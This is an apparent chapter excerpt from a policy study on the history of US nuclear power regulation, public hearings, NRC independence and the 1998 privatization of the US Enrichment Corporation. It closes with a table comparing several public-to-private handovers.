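The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nearly all nuclear technology under the new five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes the law as concerned mainly with secrecy and weapons. Cold War worries then reversed this policy. Forecasters saw no immediate need for nuclear electricity in the United States, but Britain and the Soviet Union were making progress on power reactors. In 1953, AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned that "power hungry countries" would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the race.

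The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on technical data and directed the AEC to "encourage widespread participation" in atomic energy. In practice, this mostly let companies invest rather than giving the public a share in decisions. Companies could own reactors but had to borrow the fuel from the AEC. In August 1964, President Johnson signed a law ending that rule and called it the most significant change to atomic energy law in ten years (Johnson, 1964, *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*). The government kept the plants that enriched uranium for fuel until the 1990s.

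Some members of Congress preferred public reactors. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the AEC build six pilot plants, each with a different design. Their opponents, including the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, thought private industry would move faster, and Congress narrowly defeated the bill.

### What the companies received

Industry was less eager than Strauss had hoped. Companies had asked for access to the government's data, but by August 1955 only five utilities or groups of utilities had announced plans for a plant. The AEC offered to do research for them in its laboratories, pay for some of their own research, and lend them fuel free for seven years. The companies had to pay for construction and all operating costs except fuel.

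The industry also wanted protection from lawsuits after an accident. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor, more than they offered any other industry. General Electric told Congress that without government insurance it would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois. The Price-Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of government cover and limited the industry's total liability to the combined $560 million. According to Walker and Wellock, Senator Clinton Anderson didn't want to give industry unlimited cover, so he chose the $500 million figure "rather arbitrarily".

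Earlier that year, Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated for the AEC that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage, of which the fund would have covered 8%. The Act did help victims. Without it, a utility with only $60 million of insurance might have gone bankrupt and paid them little more than that. Congress could also vote extra money. But the Act moved part of the risk from a reactor's owners to their neighbours and to taxpayers. Congress has since made reactor owners responsible for most of the fund, while keeping the limit, and in 2024 it extended the Act to 2065.

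The government received no sale price for any of this. Electricity customers got a new source of power, but they generally had to buy from the utility that served their area, even if its reactor turned out to be expensive.

### Who entered the business

Dozens of utilities eventually owned power reactors, but just four manufacturers had designed all 104 of those running in the United States in 2010.

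| Designer | Reactors running in 2010 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 48 | 46% |
| General Electric | 35 | 34% |
| Combustion Engineering | 14 | 13% |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 7 | 7% |

These figures leave out the many orders that utilities cancelled and the plants that had already closed, so they only roughly show the manufacturers' shares of orders. Still, two companies held four fifths of the market, a narrow result for a law whose stated aim was widespread participation. Both had nuclear experience from government work. General Electric had run the plutonium works at Hanford, and Westinghouse had built the reactor for the first nuclear submarine. They might have led without that experience, because they already made much of the heavy equipment in ordinary power stations.

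### The reactor at Lagoona Beach

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, later named after Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, a type designed to produce more fuel than it uses. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with reactors cooled by ordinary water. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported internally that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

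The public learned of the warning almost by accident. That June, Strauss told a congressional hearing that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day Murray disclosed the experts' conclusions while arguing for more research money. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the report and offered it to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy only in confidence. On 2 August the commissioners approved a "conditional" permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. One of the majority admitted that they would not ordinarily approve a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme.

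Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, responded with three reforms that gave the expert committee a permanent basis in law, required publication of its reports on licence applications, and guaranteed a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC opposed all three, but Anderson had attached them to the insurance bill, which the agency badly wanted. The reforms therefore became law along with the bill's limit on companies' liability.

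Several trade unions had meanwhile begun their own challenge, saying the reactor endangered their members' health and property. Section 189 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024) requires a hearing when requested by anyone whose interest a licence may affect. *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, reports that the AEC held formal hearings and confirmed the permit in 1959, but a federal appeals court set it aside. That court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled in *International Union of E., R. & M. Wkrs. v. United States* that the AEC had to find that the reactor would be safe before it was built, not just before it began operating.

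In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. The majority accepted that the AEC could leave its final safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor. The company was building at its own risk, and the Court would not assume that the AEC would approve an unsafe reactor just because it had cost a lot. Justice Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Black. He thought that after a company had spent millions, the momentum would be on its side and no agency would want to be responsible for a white elephant.

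Douglas's point about momentum is persuasive because, although the unions could question the AEC, the AEC only had to promise to settle their main question later, when saying no would be much harder. The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and some of the fuel melted, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. The accident does not fully vindicate the unions, but it does not support the AEC's confidence either.

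### Calvert Cliffs and the end of the AEC

Opponents won a much larger victory ten years later. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major decisions. In its rules, the AEC told its licensing boards to ignore many of those effects, such as the warm water a plant would discharge, unless somebody at the hearing raised them. Environmental groups concerned about a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued the AEC.

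In July 1971 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to weigh environmental effects itself, even if nobody objected. This helped communities that had no lawyer. The ruling also forced the AEC to rewrite its procedures and delayed licences for plants across the country. The Calvert Cliffs reactors, which had prompted the case, opened in 1975 and 1977.

The 1954 Act told the AEC to promote nuclear power and also to protect people from it. Walker and Wellock write that these duties proved incompatible within one agency. In 1955 the commissioner Willard Libby feared that "unnecessary regulation" would destroy the new industry. After the Lagoona Beach dispute, the Joint Committee's staff considered separating the two jobs but advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to find enough qualified people to work only on regulation. Congress split the AEC in 1974.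 A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and another agency, now part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion.

The split seems to have helped. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of nuclear regulation, found evidence that American plants became safer after the industry lost its favourable political and regulatory position. But the study covers the whole dismantling of that position, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the 1974 law. And after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new agency, the NRC.

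### How much power the hearings gave

The hearings gave outsiders very little power, if power is measured by licences refused. In 1984 a licensing board denied a licence for the newly built Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of the construction. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, and the plant got its licence later that year. At Shoreham, on Long Island, the NRC licensed a finished reactor in 1989, but the utility had already agreed with New York State to close it. The decisive opposition came from state and county governments, which had refused to take part in evacuation plans.

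Hearings had more effect on the rules for all plants. In the early 1970s so many opponents questioned the emergency cooling systems that the AEC held one long national hearing on them. Witnesses revealed that some of the AEC's own engineers shared the doubts. The AEC then lowered the temperature limit for the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, and tightened other requirements. These changes would have disappointed a neighbour who wanted to stop a particular plant, but they probably made many plants safer.

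Critics of hearings argue that they cost too much for what they achieve. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) describes them as long, expensive and often unrelated to important safety questions. Orrick is a law firm that advises energy companies, but delays do cost money. If a utility has borrowed $5 billion at 8 per cent to build a plant, each year the finished plant stands idle costs $400 million in interest, or more than $1 million a day. Under the old procedure, which required one licence for construction and another for operation, a late hearing could keep a finished plant idle. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for both licences at once, so most of the argument can take place before they spend the money.

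It is harder to show that hearings kept companies from building. NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) made most hearings less formal because the agency expected many new applications. Congress also raised the NRC's budget by two thirds to prepare for them, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), but the expected revival did not happen. Only two reactors from that wave, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, produced electricity, and they cost more than $30 billion. Cheap natural gas and construction problems caused much of this failure. Simpler hearings may have helped a little, but they could not make the reactors affordable.

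Hearings rarely changed decisions on individual plants, but they exposed information and led to court rulings and to rules that the Atomic Energy Commission would not have adopted on its own. So I don't think either side is quite right.

### Hearings on a deadline

Congress and the White House have since pressed the NRC to decide faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave it 25 months to decide on certain applications that reuse an approved design, and directed it not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily, which was Libby's concern in 1955. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, gave the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for any new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one can keep running. It also required the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

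The NRC's March proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), explained that the agency could not meet these deadlines under its old hearing schedule. The NRC issued the final rule in October. Most hearings should now finish in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The rule applies to hearing opportunities that open from about early December 2026.

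| | Before 2026 | Under the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing that an affected person requests | Usually began after NRC staff finished their technical review | Begins as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts an objection |
| Hearing that the law requires even if nobody objects | Checked the staff's finished review | Takes place early in the review |
| Time limit | Targets that the NRC could miss | Strict deadlines |

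The right to demand a hearing and the safety standards for a licence both remain, but the right becomes harder to use. Suppose the staff need 15 months to review a reactor, and a hearing begins in month 4 and lasts 10 months. Opponents would finish arguing in month 14, before the staff publish their conclusions. Under the March proposal, opponents could raise a new objection if those conclusions contained materially different information, but after a certain date they would also have to meet the stricter test for reopening a case. They would also have to supply more of their evidence at the outset, which is easier for a company with its own engineers than for a residents' group.

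The NRC expected the proposal to save the public, industry and government $51.7 million over five years. About $10 million a year is tiny compared with the price of a reactor, but getting decisions sooner may be worth much more to investors. The new schedule may help opponents in one respect, because an early hearing can influence a design before the staff and the company have settled on it.

The hearing that the law requires even when nobody objects has become a weaker check. Exchange Monitor (2026) reports that these hearings used to confirm that the staff's review was adequate, which they can hardly do if the staff have barely started. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule that took effect in May, prepared for the change. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains that the rule removed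 the requirement for specific environmental findings at these hearings. The NRC must still study environmental effects, as Calvert Cliffs required, but courts do not always require a separate study for each plant. Patel's *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* (2026) reported in July that an appeals court had let the agency rely on a general analysis when it renews licences.

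The expert committee that had warned about Lagoona Beach is losing some of its work too. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a November rule that directs the committee towards new kinds of reactor and other important safety questions. The committee's chairman supports the rule. Under it, the committee would probably still have reviewed a fast breeder in 1956, but it might now pay less attention to a familiar design in an unsuitable place.

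### Commissioners whom the President can dismiss

The 1974 law gave NRC commissioners fixed terms and allowed the President to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without citing any of these grounds.

A year later the Supreme Court decided a similar case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, report that the justices ruled six to three that a president may dismiss the heads of such agencies without cause. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. The ruling did not specifically address the NRC's own law, but a commissioner who sued under that law would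 now have little chance of winning.

Chief Justice Roberts argued that the ruling increased accountability because officials answer to the President, who answers to the people. This is a pure form of Grant and Keohane's delegation model, and it has some appeal, since voters who think the NRC is too slow or too lenient now know whom to blame. But a national election is a very crude way to judge a decision about one reactor, and the people living near it would be as badly outnumbered as the families on the Indio river.

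The President is also the industry's chief promoter. Executive Order 14300 aims to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. Promotion and regulation remain in separate agencies, as Congress intended in 1974, but the President can now dismiss the leaders of both. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denies that his agency has given up its autonomy. He argues that soaring demand for power requires regulators to license reactors more quickly (Acharya 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*). He may be right about the demand, but a commissioner who disagreed with colleagues about safety and voted against a permit, as Murray did over Lagoona Beach in 1956, could now be dismissed for it.

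## The sale of the US uranium enrichment company

The US government let companies own reactors in 1954 but kept the plants that enriched their fuel. In July 1998 it sold the company that ran those plants, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), to stock market investors. USEC was also the only American buyer of uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, so the sale made a disarmament programme depend on an investor-owned company.

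Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium atom that reactors and bombs split for energy. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. If a plant removes 825 of the other 993, the remaining 175 atoms are 4 per cent uranium-235, which is enough for reactor fuel. If it then removes nearly all of the 168 other atoms that remain, it has weapons material, which is more than 90 per cent uranium-235. (Real plants also lose some uranium-235 in the process.) Making reactor fuel is therefore most of the work of making weapons material, and the owner of a fuel plant can adapt it to make material for bombs.

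In the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission built USEC's two plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and near Portsmouth in Ohio, to enrich uranium for weapons. It switched them to making reactor fuel in the 1960s. The plants pumped uranium gas through a long series of filters, which let the lighter uranium-235 through slightly more easily. Foreign competitors later used centrifuges, rapidly spinning cylinders that need much less electricity.

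### A company prepared for sale

President Nixon suggested in 1969 that the government should eventually leave the enrichment business. The United States was then the only supplier outside the communist world, but competitors later cut its share of the world market to about a third. Around 1990 the investment bank Smith Barney estimated that a sale could raise more than $5 billion. William Timbers, who presented this estimate to Congress, later became USEC's chief executive, according to Government Executive's *Uranium, Inc*.

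Congress created USEC in 1992 as a government-owned corporation that had to make a profit. It began operating in July 1993 under a board appointed by the President, and by the end of 1996 it had paid the Treasury $325 million in dividends.

In 1996 Congress authorized the sale under conditions that were hard to meet together. The U.S. Code required the board to get the most money for the Treasury while providing for the company's long-term survival, the continued operation of both plants and a reliable domestic uranium industry. A buyer that could close a plant would probably have paid more. Nuclear Engineering International's *USEC sale to be share offering* reported that the defence company Lockheed Martin was willing to pay more than a share offering would raise. By some accounts, that deal failed because Lockheed Martin wanted to cut 1,700 jobs.

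### What the Treasury received

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) put the government's proceeds from the sale at nearly $1.9 billion. Timbers told Congress that taxpayers had received more than $3 billion. The difference is almost entirely cash that USEC already held in its accounts at the Treasury.

| Item | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares | Nearly $1.4 billion | Investors |
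| Payment from USEC | $500 million | New borrowing by USEC |
| **GAO's figure for the proceeds** | **Nearly $1.9 billion** | |
| Cash the government kept | About $1.2 billion | USEC's accounts at the Treasury |
| **Timbers's figure** | **Over $3 billion** | |

GAO's figure is the better measure of what the sale brought in, because the government owned USEC and so already owned its cash. But the government did better by keeping all that cash than it would have under the original plan, which would have let USEC take up to $600 million of it. With the $500 million loan, USEC itself borrowed part of its own purchase price, as Intelsat did in its later buyout.

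The government also gave USEC substantial assets and favorable terms. The Energy Department transferred about 73 million pounds of natural uranium to it, more than half of it in April and May 1998. Even at April 2000's low price of about $9 a pound, that uranium would have been worth about $650 million, although selling it all at once would have lowered the price. USEC also leased both plants for a nominal rent and received electricity at less than 2 cents a kilowatt-hour and contracts with 64 nuclear utilities.

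The government kept nearly all the liabilities from the plants' earlier operation, including cleanup costs, rather than passing them to the investors. GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1995) estimated that the government's continuing obligations from the enrichment programme could cost $17.8 billion or more. The government would have owed this money even without the sale.

In 1995, GAO doubted that selling USEC made financial sense. It valued the company at $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion if the government kept it, whereas a sale would return only $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion (Falkenrath 1996, *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation*). Most of the gap came from the interest rate used to convert future income into a present value. For example, income of $100 million a year for twenty years is worth about $1.15 billion today at 6 per cent, which is close to what a government might pay to borrow.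 Investors who want a 12 per cent return would pay only about $750 million for the same income.

The lower rate makes sense only if the income is fairly safe, and USEC's was not. Its gross profit fell from $522.6 million in fiscal year 1995 to $233.6 million in 2000. The share price dropped from the $14.25 that investors had paid to $3.50 in March 2000, and some investors sued the company, alleging that it had misled them. The Treasury seems to have got a good price for the shares after all.

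### The managers who helped plan it

In the same 1995 report, GAO urged the government to give control of the sale to an official whose own job did not depend on it. USEC's managers still had a large part in choosing the method of sale. If another company had bought USEC, it could have replaced them, but a share offering let them stay.

Timbers earned $325,000 a year at the government corporation and $600,000 after the sale. In 1999 he also received a $600,000 bonus and stock options valued at more than $1 million, according to Government Executive's *Meltdown*. Federal ethics rules would normally have kept him out of a decision that affected his finances, but USEC's chairman gave him a waiver. The board approved the share offering by three votes to one, with one abstention. It kept its minutes secret until 1999, when labour unions sued to see them.

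This does not prove that self-interest decided the matter. A share offering also avoided the job cuts that Lockheed Martin wanted, which mattered to politicians from Ohio and Kentucky. One of the unions that sued had backed a rival bidder. But Congress and the public could not compare the offers until it was too late to change the decision.

Some critics also objected that officials had helped USEC and later gone to work for it. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* in 1998 that officials had tried to raise USEC's profits and sale value, and that some had later joined the company. The one official he named, Philip Sewell, had negotiated the first contract for Russian uranium while at the Energy Department in May 1993 and moved to USEC several months later. USEC was still government-owned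 at the time, so Sewell's move is weaker evidence about the sale than the general charge suggests. Still, Neff thought the contract had favoured USEC because it let the company delay paying Russia for part of the uranium, possibly until 2013.

### The warheads and the shareholders

Neff himself had proposed the Russian purchases in 1991, when American officials feared that weapons material might leak out of the collapsing Soviet Union. In February 1993 the two governments agreed that Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its warheads into reactor fuel over twenty years. The United States would buy the fuel, for which Russia expected about $12 billion. As the American "executive agent", USEC bought the fuel and resold it to utilities. The arrangement seemed ideal because customers would pay for disarmament through their ordinary fuel bills.

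USEC, however, made its own fuel and had little commercial reason to buy Russia's. Enrichment companies charge by the separative work unit, a measure of the effort put into enriching uranium. Falkenrath estimated that a unit cost USEC about $60 to produce in the mid-1990s, partly thanks to government subsidies, while Russia was to receive $82. If a utility paid $100, USEC would make $40 on a unit of its own and $18 on a Russian one. At the planned 5.5 million Russian units a year, the difference came to $121 million annually. The Russian fuel also left USEC's plants partly idle, which raised the cost of each unit they made.

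The conflict appeared before the sale. In 1996 Russia offered to supply fuel made from 18 tonnes of weapons uranium in 1997, but USEC would take only 12 tonnes' worth. Neff reported that USEC asked American officials to approve the lower amount without telling them about the larger offer. Joseph Stiglitz, a former chair of the President's Council of Economic Advisers, later told Congress that USEC had paid what amounted to "hush money" to keep its agreement with Russia secret. His testimony appears in the House Commerce Committee's *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000).

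The uranium that the Energy Department gave USEC caused another problem. USEC paid Russia for the enrichment work, about two thirds of the fuel's value, and returned an equal amount of natural uranium for Russia to sell. After the company was sold, it was selling this uranium in the same market. In September 1998, President Yeltsin threatened to end the agreement. Congress then provided $325 million to buy the natural uranium from two years of Russian deliveries, and the Energy Department agreed to keep it off the market for ten years.

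USEC was only partly responsible for the need for this rescue. Russia had already halted deliveries for much of 1997, and American and European trade restrictions made its uranium hard to sell. But the Treasury had raised USEC's value by giving it uranium, and within months taxpayers were paying to limit the damage to Russia's uranium sales. Neff had warned national security officials about the transfers in May 1998, but he says Treasury and White House officials who wanted the sale blocked any action.

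In 1999 USEC considered resigning as executive agent unless the government paid it $200 million. Timbers told Congress in April 2000 that USEC was paying more for Russian material than it could sell it for. GAO found that this was true of new contracts at market prices, but that USEC's older contracts still brought in more, on average, than it paid Russia. USEC was still making money on the purchases, though less than it had expected. The Energy Secretary wrote that USEC's real need "may be much lower, or zero". USEC dropped the demand in December 1999, after officials had begun interviewing possible replacements.

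GAO reported a year later that USEC said it recognized its national security duties, but that as a private company its priority was to stay profitable and maintain the greatest value for its shareholders. Officials at the State Department, Energy Department and National Security Council still thought USEC had done the job satisfactorily, because it accepted shipments promptly and paid on time.

### A committee without minutes

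Two months before the sale, President Clinton created the Enrichment Oversight Committee through an executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code (2014). The committee was to monitor USEC after privatization and see that the Russian agreement was fully carried out. An official of the National Security Council chaired it, and its members came from about a dozen agencies. It had much more power behind it than ITSO, because the government could appoint another executive agent.

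In December 2000 GAO found that the committee had neglected much of its assigned work:

- It had no procedure for replacing USEC, although the order required one. A National Security Council official said such a plan was unnecessary because USEC was unlikely to resign, a year after it had threatened to do so.
- It had no minutes or records of its meetings to show GAO.
- Its first two annual reports told Congress that the Russian purchases had done the domestic uranium industry no significant harm, and GAO could not work out how it had reached that conclusion. The third report, in August 2000, found that they had.
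- It lacked information. An Energy Department official said the department could not properly check USEC's claim for $200 million, because it relied on USEC for the figures. USEC replied that it had supplied everything required or requested.

The Energy Department objected that GAO focused too much on procedure and too little on results. The committee had spent a lot of time getting stalled shipments moving again. USEC's agreement with the government would also have required it to keep buying until the end of the year after it resigned, which left time to find a successor. This is a reasonable defence of the committee's work in 1999, but it offers less reassurance about what would have happened if USEC had gone bankrupt instead of resigning. The missing records would also have made it hard to hold the committee to account.

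### The promised technology and the closed plants

USEC's plan for survival depended on AVLIS, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. The Energy Department had spent more than $1.7 billion developing it. In June 1998 Timbers told the board that every day of delay in the sale would delay AVLIS too. USEC spent over $100 million more on the project, then suspended it in June 1999, less than eleven months after the sale. Timbers said the expected return was too low.

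He may have been right, but the companies that bid for USEC and the Council of Economic Advisers had thought little of the technology's prospects before the sale. Richard Miller, a policy analyst for a union at the plants, testified that the unclassified equipment was auctioned at an abandoned Kmart for less than $1 million.

Without AVLIS, USEC had two ageing plants and no complete plan to replace them. It had promised the Treasury not to close either before 2005, but the agreement allowed exceptions, including if its credit rating fell below investment grade. In February 2000, USEC's board expanded its share buyback programme and two rating agencies downgraded the company's debt to junk. In June, USEC announced that it would stop enriching uranium at Portsmouth.

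Miller accused USEC of buying back shares to lose its rating and escape the agreement. The timing doesn't prove this, since prices were falling and the two plants were running at about a quarter of capacity. But spending borrowed money on its own shares could only weaken USEC's credit, so the Treasury had accepted a promise that the company could help to cancel.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was no better able to stop the closure. By law it could not certify USEC's plants if doing so would harm a reliable domestic supply of enrichment. After the downgrade it reviewed USEC's finances and concluded that revoking the certificate would itself harm that supply. IMSO had the same difficulty when Inmarsat had no rival.

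The Energy Department then announced that it would spend $630 million, partly to keep Portsmouth ready to restart. Together with the $325 million for Russian uranium, that was half of what the government had received from the sale.

### Twenty-three transactions and a bankruptcy

The government and USEC continued to depend on each other. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2015) counted 23 transactions between the Energy Department and USEC from the sale to July 2015.

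| Purpose | Transactions |
|---|---|
| National security, including fuel for weapons work and new centrifuges | 6 |
| Running and maintaining facilities | 5 |
| Establishing USEC as a private company | 3 |
| Managing and guarding nuclear material | 3 |
| Correcting problems with earlier uranium transfers | 3 |
| Other | 3 |

Not all of these transactions were subsidies. The department sometimes bought services it needed, such as guards for weapons material, and in two cases USEC and its subsidiaries paid for access to restricted data. But the department could not always tell GAO what the transactions before 2005 had cost, partly because it had changed its accounting system, so taxpayers cannot know whether the sale made or lost money overall.

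The Russian purchases ended in 2013, after twenty years, with all 500 tonnes of weapons uranium converted into fuel. USEC stopped enriching at Paducah in May of that year. The plant used about as much electricity as the city of Memphis, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014). Demand for fuel had also fallen because Japan and Germany shut down more than 50 reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In March 2014 USEC filed for bankruptcy, planning to replace more than $600 million of debt with new debt and shares. It emerged as Centrus Energy.

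American power stations could still buy fuel abroad or from Urenco, a European company with a plant in New Mexico. But the military needs enriched uranium to produce tritium, a gas that makes nuclear weapons more powerful, and to fuel the Navy's reactors. The Energy Department holds that international agreements prevent it from using foreign enrichment technology for these purposes. After Paducah closed, the United States had no working plant that used American technology.

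The department had been trying to avoid this by supporting USEC's new centrifuge, which grew out of government research. Between June 2012 and April 2014 it contributed about $280 million, or 80 per cent of the project's cost. GAO concluded that the department had probably exceeded its legal powers in the largest of four related uranium deals. The department had charged nothing for leftover uranium that various estimates valued at zero to $300 million. It disagreed with GAO's reading of the law. In April 2014 the department put one of its laboratories in charge of the centrifuge project, with USEC as a subcontractor, so this part of the business returned to public management sixteen years after the sale.

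### Whether the government should have kept it

USEC's managers argued that hardly any private company could have prospered on the terms USEC was given. Timbers told Congress that in less than two years the market price of enrichment had fallen by 15 per cent and demand by 18 per cent, while summer power prices at Paducah had tripled. Electricity made up 55 per cent of production costs. Yet USEC could not lay off more than 500 workers in its first two years or choose freely which plants to run.

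Miller replied that USEC had proposed many of these obligations itself, and that Congress would never have approved the sale without them. USEC had also received uranium, cheap power and nearly rent-free plants, which it tended to leave out when it complained. But the plants were still old, and any owner, public or private, would have high costs if it had to keep two plants open with enough work for one.

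Nuclear Engineering International reported USEC's best argument, that a government corporation would have found it much harder to cut costs and that taxpayers would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars running capacity nobody needed. This is believable, since members of Congress from Ohio and Kentucky fought to protect the plants, and the government promised money for Portsmouth during the 2000 election campaign even though it no longer owned the company. The Energy Department had also worked on centrifuges from the 1960s to the 1980s without replacing the old plants.

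But public ownership did not have to produce that result. Stiglitz pointed out that USEC's competitors were all substantially state-owned, and European companies among them had built the centrifuges that USEC lacked.

A public owner would have had a clearer advantage in the Russian purchases. Falkenrath thought any company would have protected its profits as USEC did, but he argued that the government could order a public corporation to accept lower ones. USEC's conduct in 1996 shows that government ownership was not enough without supervision, but later that year the government directed USEC to sign a five-year contract at prices acceptable to Russia. After the sale, the government could refuse USEC's demands or replace the company, but it could no longer order it to accept lower profits.

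The private company's interests could also hurt its customers. In December 2000 USEC filed a trade complaint against Urenco and Eurodif, its main European competitors, while negotiating a lower price with Russia. Neff calculated in *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* that, on the terms USEC wanted, it would pay Russia about $73 per unit of enrichment and could resell it for $105. Utilities feared that a successful complaint would add about $1 billion a year to their fuel costs.

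Defenders of the sale can argue that the warhead programme worked. A former Treasury official told Government Executive that the programme, not the share price, was the proper measure of success, and by that standard the outcome was very good. The programme also required an emergency appropriation, a threat to replace USEC and repeated intervention by officials.

The government could have sold the fuel business and left the Russian purchases with a small public corporation, as Neff proposed in 1998, or let several companies compete to buy the uranium. Either option would probably have lowered the sale price, because exclusive control of the Russian supply made USEC more valuable. But the disarmament programme would not have depended on the profits of one troubled company. Keeping the whole business public might well have kept two uneconomic plants open for longer, so Neff's proposal looks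 better than either the actual sale or continued public ownership.

### Paying for new plants

The government is now paying several companies to rebuild the industry. In 2025 the Energy Department signed contracts that let six companies bid for enrichment work. On 5 January 2026 it awarded $2.7 billion over ten years to three of them and gave a smaller sum to a fourth company for research (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026).

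| Recipient | Award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| American Centrifuge Operating, part of Centrus | $900 million | More highly enriched fuel for new kinds of reactor |
| General Matter, an American startup | $900 million | The same |
| Orano Federal Services, part of the French company Orano | $900 million | Fuel for ordinary reactors |
| Global Laser Enrichment | $28 million | Laser enrichment technology |

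The $2.7 billion is more than the government received for USEC in 1998, but not after adjusting for inflation. The companies will get the money only as they reach agreed milestones, and must raise much of the capital elsewhere. Orano's project alone will cost about $5 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE awards USD2.7 billion to strengthen US uranium enrichment*.

Centrus signed its contract in July 2026. Patel (2026), in *Centrus Signs $900M DOE Contract*, reported that this cleared the way for it to run its existing Ohio centrifuges commercially. Those centrifuges are the only ones in the country producing the more highly enriched fuel. In October Centrus shipped the first new centrifuge for an expansion at Piketon, the site of the old Portsmouth plant (World Nuclear News, *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion*, 2026). It expects the new capacity in 2029.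 The country still has a large Russian supply to replace, 20 to 25 per cent of its enriched uranium, according to Energy Department figures in EconoTimes' *Centrus Begins Shipping Equipment for Ohio Uranium Expansion* (2026).

General Matter has leased land at Paducah, the other old site, but had not yet operated an enrichment plant when it won its award, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US Department of Energy selects companies to expand domestic enrichment capacity* (2026).

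With three large suppliers instead of one, the government could more easily let a failing company close, and utilities could buy from the others. The military may have less choice, because Orano probably can't use French technology to supply uranium for weapons work or naval reactors if the Energy Department keeps to its reading of the international agreements. Unless General Matter succeeds with an American design, the government may again depend on USEC's successor for military uranium.

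## Comparing the cases and drawing criteria from them

The table compares the seven handovers on the questions asked at the start. In most cells, "then" separates the old arrangement from the new one.

| Handover | Who can appoint and remove | Who can see | Who can penalize | Service and price | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELSAT, 2001 | Member states and their telephone companies, then shareholders | Members, then regulators, courts and investors | Members but no court, then courts, the FCC and customers with a rival supplier | One price for every country, then market prices with temporary protection for poor countries | Sale price to former members, later gains and losses to investors and lenders |
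| Landsat, 1985, reversed from 1992 | Officials, then EOSAT's parent companies, then officials again | Congress throughout | Congress through the budget, but EOSAT only through its contract | About $650 a scene, then up to $4,400, now free | Taxpayers paid for the satellites throughout |
| Internet backbone, 1995 | The NSF through its contract, then each carrier's owners | Congress and an inspector general, then few outsiders | The NSF and Congress, then merger regulators and customers who can switch | Research users at public expense, then anyone who pays | No sale price, and carriers keep their profits |
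| ICANN, 2016 | The Commerce Department could replace ICANN, then five groups together can remove its board | Little change | The Commerce Department and review panels, then the five groups, review panels and California | Same service, with a US limit on .com prices | Fees from companies that run and sell domain names |
| Panama Canal, 1999 | The US President, then Panama's President, cabinet and legislature | US auditors, then Panama's Comptroller General after the spending | The US President and Congress, then Panama's legislature and voters | Tolls to cover costs, then tolls for profit | Mostly to American trade, then to Panama's treasury |
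| Nuclear power, 1954 | The government, then each company's owners | Almost nobody, then anyone who follows the hearings | Congress, then also a regulator and the courts at a neighbour's request | No commercial electricity, then power from the local utility | No sale price, but public research aid and a limit on companies' liability |
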